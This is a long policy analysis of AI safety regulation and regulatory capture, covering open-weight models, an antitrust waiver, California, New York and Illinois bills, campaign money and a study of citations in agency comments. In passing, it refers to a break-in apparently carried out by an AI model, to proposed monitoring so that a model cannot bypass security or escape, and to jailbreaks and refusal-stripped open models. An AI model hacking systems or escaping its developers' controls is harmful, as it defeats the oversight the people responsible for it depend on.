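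Sacks could answer that he was complaining about a "frenzy" of state laws, not just one. Fifty states with slightly different rules would create a lot of legal work for a company of any size. He could also say that thresholds protect a startup only while it stays small. A challenger that wants to overtake Anthropic will eventually have to train a very large model, and it may cross the computing threshold long before it has a legal staff like Anthropic's. The revenue threshold reduces this problem, because the heaviest duties don't apply until the challenger's revenue passes it. A federal testing law with only a computing threshold would be more worrying.

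Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run, are a harder case. Their developers can publish safety frameworks and test models before release as easily as OpenAI can, but they cannot monitor how people use the copies, ban dangerous users or recall a model that turns out to be unsafe. Newsom's November recommendations would let officials order an emergency shutdown. OpenAI could comply by switching off its servers, but the developer of an open-weight model could not shut down copies running on other people's computers.

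A law that required every developer to monitor all use of its models would therefore effectively ban powerful open-weight models, even if it never mentioned them, and remove some of the closed companies' cheapest competitors. Such a law would be good evidence for the charge that safety warnings keep rivals out, but not conclusive evidence, because the lack of controls on open models is a real safety problem. Third parties already distribute versions of these models with the refusals removed. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that misuse of such versions is hard to prevent once they are publicly available.

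Legislators could reduce the suspicion by basing a developer's duty on the danger its model poses. They might require the developer to show that its model gives no serious help with biological weapons, even after someone has removed its refusals. Open developers would probably fail this test more often than closed ones, if closed developers could show that outsiders had no way to remove the refusals. But they would fail because of what people could do with their models, not because of how they sold them.

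Willison reports that Anthropic says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which is a cheap way to catch up. Nichols (2026) reports in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that in July Jensen Huang circulated a letter supporting open-weight models, and that AI's biggest companies except Anthropic signed it.

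### An exemption from antitrust law

The word "cartel" refers mainly to Amodei's request for help with antitrust law. Two different exemptions are under discussion. In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to Mills, it would let AI companies share information about distillation and other national security threats, and its sponsors say the ban on price-fixing would still apply. Amodei's September essay suggested a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations". That waiver could go further than the bill if the conversations were about how fast to build AI.

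The Banks–Schiff bill would let Anthropic warn OpenAI about a hacking group attacking them both, which seems unlikely to hurt customers. Sharing information about distillation is a little more suspicious, because it would also help both companies fend off cheaper imitators.

An agreement to slow down is much closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Holland & Knight lists three things such an agreement might limit: the computing power used for training, how companies structure training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Each limit would restrict what competitors can produce. The firm cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that barred its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court rejected the idea that competition itself was too dangerous to allow, and the AI companies would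 be making a similar argument.

Sacks's advice that the companies should just slow down avoids part of this problem, because either company could legally slow down by itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that in November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. But Sacks also wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". An agreement between the two leaders might land them in court, so his advice doesn't show that they can do without a waiver.

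A private cartel may not be very practical either. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, notes that Mark Zuckerberg "certainly wants no part of one". If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down while Meta did not, Meta could take their customers. A statute would solve this problem by binding Meta too. Legislators would set the terms in public, so the arrangement would no longer be a cartel, but Anthropic and OpenAI might get much the same protection from it.

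Gomez is more concerned about who would qualify as an evaluator. He compares the plan to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 1975 decision to recognise three firms as official bond raters. By his account, the commission never published criteria for other firms to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings, and the raters later gave top grades to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. Amodei's November plan would let government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. To avoid the same problems, the government would have to publish its licensing criteria and probably stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators.

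### Share sales and cheaper models

The leading companies have a motive to hold rivals back. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Goldman Sachs analysts don't expect it to generate positive annual free cash flow until 2030, and its growth will depend partly on withstanding pricing pressure from rivals, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. In June OpenAI was planning its own listing for as early as the autumn, according to WTOP News' *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts* (2026).

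Much of the pricing pressure comes from open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the best closed American ones. Von Thun says the leading companies "don't have huge moats". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware it was "very suspicious timing asking for pacing", although she believes the companies are also worried about safety.

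The four-month gap complicates the charge, however, because open models could catch up if the American leaders alone slowed down for six months. A slowdown protects the leaders only if it also slows the developers behind them. A purely selfish leader would therefore combine it with limits on Chinese developers, and OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. But a leader who sincerely feared a catastrophe would ask for the same combination, since slowing down does little good if somebody less careful builds the dangerous model.

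Amodei has been asking for testing and audits since 2023, so the timing doesn't settle the question either. The companies may be more insistent now partly because of competition from open models, but the break-in at Hugging Face might also be part of the reason.

Anthropic and OpenAI could profit from strict rules, but that doesn't make their warnings false, just as the bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists wrong about drink. The critics mostly accept that the danger may be real. Sacks thinks that Anthropic exaggerates, but in 2025 he called loss of control a legitimate concern, and in his September post he admitted that he could not see what the companies saw in their laboratories. Sacks and Gomez have interests of their own, so their assurances that lighter or different rules would be enough deserve no more trust than the companies' unsupported warnings.

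### Too little regulation and too much

Critics now accuse the same reports of producing both too little regulation and too much. Both criticisms could be right if a law were light for the leading companies and heavy for everyone else. For example, a law could require companies to publish a safety framework and monitor users around the clock, as the leaders already do. Anthropic would hardly have to change anything, while the developer of an open-weight model would have to leave the market. Both failures occurred with Gomez's rating agencies, whose official designation kept competitors out but did not make the ratings any good.

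SB 53 does not follow this pattern. It requires fairly little of the leading companies and even less of small developers, so the complaint that it is too weak is more convincing than the complaint that it keeps rivals out. Amodei's plan doesn't fit the pattern neatly either, because a government power to block Anthropic's models would be a serious constraint on the company. Whether the plan would be even harder on challengers depends on details such as thresholds, fees and waiting times.

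To check whether the competitors' charge applies to a particular bill, legislators could ask each developer what it would have to change to comply and what share of its revenue that would cost. They could also compare the amendments that companies request in private with their public essays. A company that wants safety should still support a testing law that covers only itself and its closest peers. If it loses interest once the bill exempts smaller rivals, or presses for monitoring duties that open developers cannot meet when pre-release testing would address the same danger, the charge is probably right.

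## Do the companies get the laws they ask for?

Some critics find the rules too weak and others think the rules shut out rivals, but both groups assume that the leading AI companies largely get the laws they want. This assumption is partly testable, because several companies put their requests in writing and legislators then amended the bills in public.

### What would prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars often diagnose capture by looking at who gained from a rule. Since every rule helps somebody, such a search almost always succeeds. They call an industry's benefit from a regulation "deeply insufficient" as evidence of capture. They ask anyone who alleges it to give an account of the public interest precise enough to be proved wrong, to show that the policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and to show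 that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose a developer asks for a law on incident reports and the legislature passes one. The public probably benefits too, and the legislature may have planned the law anyway. Now suppose the bill originally set a 24-hour reporting deadline, as accident investigators had recommended. The developer's lobbyist asked for 30 days to avoid bad publicity, and a week later the committee agreed. The second case would come close to meeting the test.

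An AI executive's essay can show what a company wants, but not why a legislator agreed. A letter that writers have long quoted as proof of regulatory capture has a similar limit. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the federal railroad commission, writing that the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads". Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only what one interested observer expected to happen.

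Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, industry influence makes a rule less useful, but the rule is still better than nothing.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls this test "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss admit there may be no case that satisfies it without controversy. Companies rarely write down that they are acting against the public interest, so a strict reading will miss some real capture. The public interest is also hard to identify. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, an online magazine, that it could be inferred from the statutes a legislature has enacted, but that helps little when the dispute is over what a statute should contain. For AI bills, a reasonable substitute is a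 recommendation from people outside the companies, or the text that a legislature passed before a governor weakened it.

### The bills

| Measure | What legislators first proposed | What the companies wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules without a general exemption for open-source software | Google asked in 2021 for open-source software to fall outside the act | The act exempts many open-source systems |
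| California SB 1047 (2024) | A new state division for frontier models; enforcement before any harm | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic asked for amendments, then cautiously accepted the result | The legislature made many of Anthropic's changes; Newsom vetoed the bill |
| California SB 53 (2025) | A narrower successor to SB 1047 | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked California not to duplicate the EU's code | Enacted without audits or a shutdown duty |
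| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Binding safety duties; penalties up to $30 million | Leading the Future, a political group funded partly by OpenAI's president, attacked its sponsor | The governor substituted text close to SB 53; penalties up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Published frameworks, with outside audits of them | OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it | Enacted |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Standards for independent AI auditors | OpenAI endorsed both after they had passed the legislature | Enacted |
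| Federal FRONTIER Act (2026) | National transparency rules that stop states adding their own | OpenAI wants national rules; Anthropic opposes broad pre-emption | Pending; a November rewrite would let stricter state laws stand |

The EU text matches Google's request, but this doesn't prove that the request changed the text or that any change was bad for the public. Universities and small software firms benefit from open-source software too.

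The newsletter essay *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* lists what SB 1047 still contained when the legislature passed it, including a duty to be able to shut a model down, safety requirements that applied before training, yearly outside audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It says Anthropic "publicly supported" the bill, which is stronger than what the company wrote in its letter to Newsom. It also says a $140 million network of political committees backed the opposition, which cannot be right if the network is Leading the Future, because that group began only in August 2025.

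The veto of SB 1047 gave OpenAI the outcome it wanted. Anthropic had got many of its amendments and told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the bill did not become law. Because the leading companies were divided, it is hard to say that "the industry" killed it.

SB 53 left out the shutdown duty, the pre-training requirements and the audits. According to the newsletter essay, the Chamber of Progress, a trade group backed by Google, Amazon and Meta, said the new law "does not impose any meaningful safety duty". The essay takes this as confirmation that the industry got what it demanded. The remark could also have been a complaint that the law created paperwork without making anyone safer.

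SB 53 does not require the third-party evaluations that California's working group had recommended, so on that point it falls short of a standard that no company wrote. Companies and their trade groups had lobbied against the stricter bill, but it is much harder to show that their lobbying caused the omission, because Senator Wiener had just lost one bill to a veto and had an obvious reason to write a narrower one. If this was capture, it was probably the weak kind, since California now receives safety information that it did not get before.

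New York made a larger change in less time. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act with binding safety duties. Governor Kathy Hochul then replaced much of the text with language that Axios, as quoted in the newsletter essay, called "nearly verbatim" to SB 53. The final act kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is stricter than California's. The policy clearly moved towards what the industry would prefer, but attack advertisements against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, do not explain the governor's decision. She may have wanted New York's rules to match California's, which would also suit companies that dislike having different rules in each state.

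The two leading companies most clearly got what they asked for in Illinois. According to the newsletter essay, OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill in May 2026 was the first time it had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill. The essay objects that the auditors would check a company's own framework and not its models. A company could leave a known risk out of its framework and still pass. This is a serious weakness, but calling it capture would take evidence that legislators had meant to require audits of the models and gave way to the companies.

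### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI had backed audits in Illinois in May. In late August, about two weeks before Lehane's post, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that the state should amend the law "to expand safeguards", as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. The amendment would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and to strengthen their own security so that a model could not escape.

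The request closely follows the events of the Hugging Face break-in. A company rarely uses its own accident to propose a rule covering that kind of accident, as this one did. The amendment would also bind Anthropic, which had disclosed similar break-ins.

News outlets describe OpenAI's earlier position inconsistently. Engadget says the company opposed SB 53 in 2024, but that year's bill was SB 1047. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, also says OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In its August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned about duplication and a patchwork of state laws, a milder position than "opposed" suggests. A company can hold that view and still want some rules, though California would have had a weaker law if it had prevailed.

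The change also extended to consumer protection. In September, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) described OpenAI's part in negotiating a California chatbot law named after a teenager who killed himself after consulting ChatGPT. The company had apparently decided it would do better by bargaining over state laws than by opposing them.

This probably doesn't give OpenAI control over the result. Newsom's November recommendations, which include mandatory independent testing, go well beyond the LinkedIn post. California also passes many laws that businesses dislike. According to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*, Newsom signed 22 of the 25 major privacy and AI bills he received in 2026. One of them stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline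 or dismiss workers. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that he signed it although the business group CalChamber opposed it.

### Who may regulate

The industry has lost most often on pre-emption. On 1 July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

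President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, celebrated the order. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC replied that a president cannot abolish state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports.

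In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework in which Congress would stop states from regulating how companies develop AI and from holding developers liable when someone else uses a model unlawfully. Google and OpenAI had both lobbied for uniform federal rules, according to The Decoder's *White House AI plan hands Big Tech the federal preemption*. The liability provision would be especially valuable to developers, because people harmed by a criminal's use of a model could no longer sue its developer under a state AI law that imposes such liability.

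Reactions to the White House's AI framework split along commercial lines. Gold (2026), in *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*, quotes an Andreessen Horowitz lobbyist who called it "a big step". Brad Carson, who leads the Anthropic-backed group Public First Action, compared it to saccharine. House Republican leaders quickly endorsed it, but AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) noted that a bill would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

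In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have had to admit licensed auditors every six months and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

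In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would have stopped states from putting new duties on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would instead make federal law a minimum that states could exceed. If, for example, Congress gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and California gave them 48, California's deadline would still apply.

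Amodei asked for much the same arrangement in November. He shouldn't be credited with Trahan's rewrite, though, because her party had just won an election in which AI was a major issue. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build its successors. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers still disagreed as of 4 December about whether federal rules should override state ones.

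Opponents of state laws did better in Colorado. The state passed an AI act in 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mostly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

This example comes closer to Carpenter's standard than anything in the table. An enacted statute provides the benchmark, court records document xAI's action, and the law moved in the direction xAI wanted. It is unclear how much xAI's suit contributed, since the Justice Department's may have worried Colorado more. People also disagree about whether the original act served the public well. xAI acted through a lawsuit, and there is no sign that a safety report helped.

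In May, the technology trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

### The cancelled order and the Accord

Companies also disagreed about whether the federal government should examine models before release. According to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, the White House invited the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI to a ceremony earlier in 2026 where Trump was to sign an executive order that would have created a voluntary government review of up to 90 days. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg each spoke to Trump, David Sacks told officials that the order was unnecessary, and the White House cancelled the ceremony by the next morning. OpenAI had supported the order. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it".

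If the account is right, two executives privately helped stop a measure that called only for cooperation. In September Musk publicly endorsed a version of Amodei's plan to slow the industry. He may have changed his mind after the summer's break-ins, but a legislator who heard only his September statement would be misled about his record.

The victory lasted only until June, when Trump ordered a voluntary review of frontier models after all, seemingly because of their hacking abilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Companies then found that a voluntary system can be quite forceful. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that Amazon had flagged a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) of the type that eventually led the government to put export controls on Anthropic. The government and the companies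 had no agreed scale for deciding when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify export controls. Altman called his own company's talks with the government "a very productive process".

Lehane asked Congress for binding rules in September, when little time was left to act before the midterm elections. A week later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before then was essentially gone.

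The companies instead got the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, keep an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent external auditor and provide board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

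Signing the Accord was consistent with Amodei's and Lehane's requests for binding law, since a company can accept a small step while asking for a bigger one. But the president could now present the Accord as an alternative to regulation, with signatures from the people who had been asking for regulation. Founders and investors at a San Francisco technology week were delighted with the hands-off approach, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. Huang, who had said that companies could pace themselves, got something close to what he wanted. The Accord contains nothing like the government power to block dangerous models that Amodei had asked for in June.

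On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities in 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

### Campaign money on both sides

In the 2026 elections, people connected to the leading companies paid for opposing campaigns. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, began in August 2025 and says it raised $125 million by the end of that year. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the group's largest named donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, who together gave $25 million, and Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Public First wants stricter rules, and its backers include Anthropic and Amodei.

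| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Leading backers | Andreessen Horowitz; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending in the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

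These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own total. The success rates are not comparable because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the groups' spending through official filings. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

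Both networks spent more on Bores's race than on any other. Bores, who had written the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in New York, and his race drew $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the networks spent in primaries. He lost in June. Leading the Future, which opposed him, could reasonably claim a success, but his supporters had spent almost twice as much as his opponents, so money alone does not explain the result. Legislators in other states might still conclude that writing an AI law could lead to an $8 million campaign against them.

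By November that threat looked weaker. Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost a normally safe seat, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

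Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat with help from Public First, which gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Anthropic, which his law regulates, therefore helped pay for his election through Public First. The money seems to have been a response to his views, since he wrote both bills before the 2026 campaign and the first was stricter than Anthropic wanted. It still invites suspicion of capture, and it could make him more reluctant to displease Anthropic in future.

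Both networks have also been criticized over transparency. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules. HR NEWS notes that the groups calling for tougher rules also have a transparency problem.

For much of 2026, OpenAI's public position was hard to reconcile with the donations of its president, Greg Brockman. In May, the company endorsed audits in Illinois while a network he had helped to fund was campaigning against the author of New York's safety law. Brockman gave the money personally, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI wanted. In September, when the company asked Congress for mandatory rules, he backed out of giving the network another $25 million, according to a New York Times report cited in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. The Brockmans' political giving over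 the election cycle still came to $50 million, mostly for Republican campaigns, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

Official lobbying reports can't establish what a company says in private. A company must tell Congress how much it spends on federal lobbying and which bills its lobbyists discuss, but not which side they took. It could file nearly the same report whether it spent $1 million supporting the FRONTIER Act or trying to remove the act's audits.

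### Winners and losers

Anthropic has done fairly well in the states. It endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, which both became law, and the broad pre-emption it opposes has failed so far. It has done worse at the federal level, where it asked for binding tests and got a voluntary accord. In June the government also restricted its newest models, and Anthropic had to take products offline, which suggests that it has not captured its federal regulator.

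OpenAI got the veto of SB 1047 in 2024 but not the single national standard it has wanted since at least 2025. It has adapted by supporting state bills that resemble one another. Meta and xAI have had success in blocking measures. They stopped a federal order for a few weeks, and xAI may also have stopped the original Colorado act. Andreessen Horowitz has won friendly statements from the White House, but Congress has not enacted the pre-emption the firm wants.

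These disagreements make it misleading to say that "the industry" gets its way. Carpenter's definition refers to the interests of the regulated industry, but AI developers do not share a single interest on pre-emption. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, add that a rule can match an industry's wishes because the public wants the same thing. This is probably true of incident reporting, which almost everyone in the debate now supports.

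The critics' best evidence is that the California, New York and Illinois laws mainly require practices that Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted or were willing to accept. None requires developers to prove a model is safe before releasing it, even though Anthropic's Amodei has asked for a rule of roughly that kind.

This has innocent explanations. Governors may have been cautious about a young technology, and an existing practice is easier to write into law. The next few months should provide better evidence, because California and Congress are both considering rules that would cost the leading companies more. If Anthropic and OpenAI support mandatory testing in their essays while their lobbyists ask for longer deadlines, narrower definitions or auditors of their own choosing, and legislators grant those requests, the second and third parts of Carpenter's test would be much easier to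 meet.

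## Whose evidence reaches the regulators?

A company can influence a rule without asking for anything specific if officials rely on it for their facts. When a lobbyist asks for a longer deadline and a committee grants it, the change shows up in the bill. It is much harder to detect the effect of a test result that persuaded the committee, months earlier, to worry about biological weapons rather than surveillance. Dickinson argues that regulatory capture is more likely in industries like AI, where the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the firms.

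### Flooding an agency or helping a friend

*Information capture* is influence gained by controlling the evidence regulators depend on or by overwhelming them with it. The law professor Wendy Wagner developed the idea in a 2010 article on US federal agencies. An agency that proposes a rule normally has to invite public comments and consider them before finalizing it. Suppose a chemical company responds with 900 pages of technical data. The agency's staff have to work through it, because a court might strike down a rule that ignored something important. A charity with one part-time scientist can't check the data before the deadline. The company may get its way because nobody else can keep up, even if every page is accurate.

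In 2006, the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff proposed a different theory, which described lobbying as a subsidy to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist. Legislators have little time and few staff, so they welcome free research and help with drafting. This help can change what a legislature does without changing anyone's mind. For example, a state senator who wants a law on AI incidents might have one aide who covers technology. If a company gives the aide its incident records and a workable definition, the senator may finish the bill this year. A colleague who wants to restrict military AI gets no such help and may never finish her bill.

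A published system card also gives legislators free research, though the company's opponents can use it too.

If Wagner's theory describes AI policy well, agencies' public files should be full of technical material from companies. If Hall and Deardorff are right, companies will give much of their help privately to officials who already agree with them, and little of it will appear in the public files.

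### Citations in 2,664 public comments

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. They kept 40 dockets, from 10 federal agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. The search returned 13,698 comments. They removed the very short ones, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, leaving 2,664 comments.

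They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash language model to find the citations in each comment. To check its accuracy, they labelled 101 comments by hand. The model found about 90 per cent of the sentences that contained citations, and about 82 per cent of the sentences it returned were correct. Errors of this size would distort the results only if the model did worse on one group's comments than on another's.

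The researchers then sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal citations, government resources and websites. Simple rules, such as looking for a .gov address, were enough to classify most of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched the web for the rest, and the researchers kept only its high-confidence answers. They checked 623 of those by hand and found 620 correct. The final set contained 26,540 citations, more than half of them to websites.

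Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues compared comments of equal length. They also accounted for some organisations commenting repeatedly and some dockets attracting more citations than others.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length | Approximate number in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
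| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Civil society organisations cited more of every kind of source. Businesses relied mostly on websites.

Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They add that companies often call for "evidence-based" policy but supply less evidence than most other organisations, and they think this supports Casper and colleagues' suspicion that the phrase can be a delaying tactic.

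The gap between industry and its critics is smaller if trade associations count as part of industry. Trade associations cited about three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

### Citing one's own work

More than half of the 779 commenters in the self-citation analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them (about 5 per cent) made 54.8 per cent of all the self-citations. These 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade groups, so heavy self-citation seems to be a habit of particular organisations rather than of industry in general.

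Businesses cited their own research 117 times, and 64.1 per cent of those citations were to preprints, papers released before formal peer review. The figure for universities was 38.5 per cent. Agencies could therefore be receiving company research before anyone independent has checked it. But AI researchers of all kinds publish preprints, which made up 41.9 per cent of all the research citations. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between groups in how often they cited preprints overall, and they suggest further study of the result on businesses' own research.

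They also write in their discussion that businesses cite their own research most often, but the study's figures contradict this. Businesses' own papers made up 15.6 per cent of the research they cited, compared with 40.3 per cent for universities.

A simple count of citations can also mislead. The GPT-4 study that OpenAI cited to a federal agency in 2024 counts the same as a link to a newspaper article, but the study was probably much more relevant to the agency's decision.

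### What the count leaves out

Tran and colleagues measured what evidence commenters cited. They didn't examine why commenters cited it, and they don't know whether regulators used it. Many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final rule to compare with the comments. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media, which their data do not cover.

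They also don't know what the cited websites contained. This is a serious gap for research on safety reports, because companies usually publish system cards on their own websites, so a system card would normally fall into the same category as a marketing page.

The study is also a weak test of flooding because it compares comments of equal length. A company that sends 80 pages could overwhelm an agency more easily than a charity that sends eight, even if the charity cites more sources per page. Tran and colleagues excluded reports attached to a comment, where a company might put its technical data, but this probably changed the totals very little because only 165 submissions had more than one attachment. Their "business" category covers all kinds of companies, and a frontier developer may behave quite differently from a hospital supplier commenting on medical software.

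Evidence in a comment can get an agency's attention without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former officials of the Environmental Protection Agency, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may acknowledge a comment mainly to protect the rule in court.

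State legislatures, not federal agencies, wrote the most important AI safety laws so far, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Legislators can take evidence from anyone without opening a docket. California's working group published a draft of its report before SB 53 passed. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 responses to the draft, and academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter. Companies clearly did not crowd out the other groups, although one detailed response might have mattered more than ten short ones.

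Legislators also seem to choose evidence that suits them. According to a study that Tran and colleagues cite, congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties rely on largely different research. Only 5 per cent of the papers they cited were cited by both sides. This fits Hall and Deardorff's theory better than Wagner's, but it doesn't show who gave the legislators the papers.

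### Who sets the agenda

Most contact between companies and officials leaves no public record, so researchers have to ask people who see it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models. The researchers showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

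Experts named agenda-setting, which means influencing which issues officials consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and management of the information that officials see in nine. The media and the status of industry figures among policymakers each came up in seven. Information overload, the mechanism closest to Wagner's theory, was also on the list but was not among the six named most often, which agrees with the results from the public comments.

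Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. A majority worried that capture could lead to weak rules or none, while fewer worried about rules that keep out competitors. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through personal contacts. Showing people a list may also have prompted them to mention things they would otherwise have forgotten. The interviews are good evidence of what informed outsiders believed in early 2024, before any of the state safety laws passed, but weaker evidence of what companies achieved.

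If the experts are right about agenda-setting, safety reports could have the effect Shoker fears even if no official cites them and no company lobbies for it. A legislative aide looking for a topic would find more material on the dangers companies test for.

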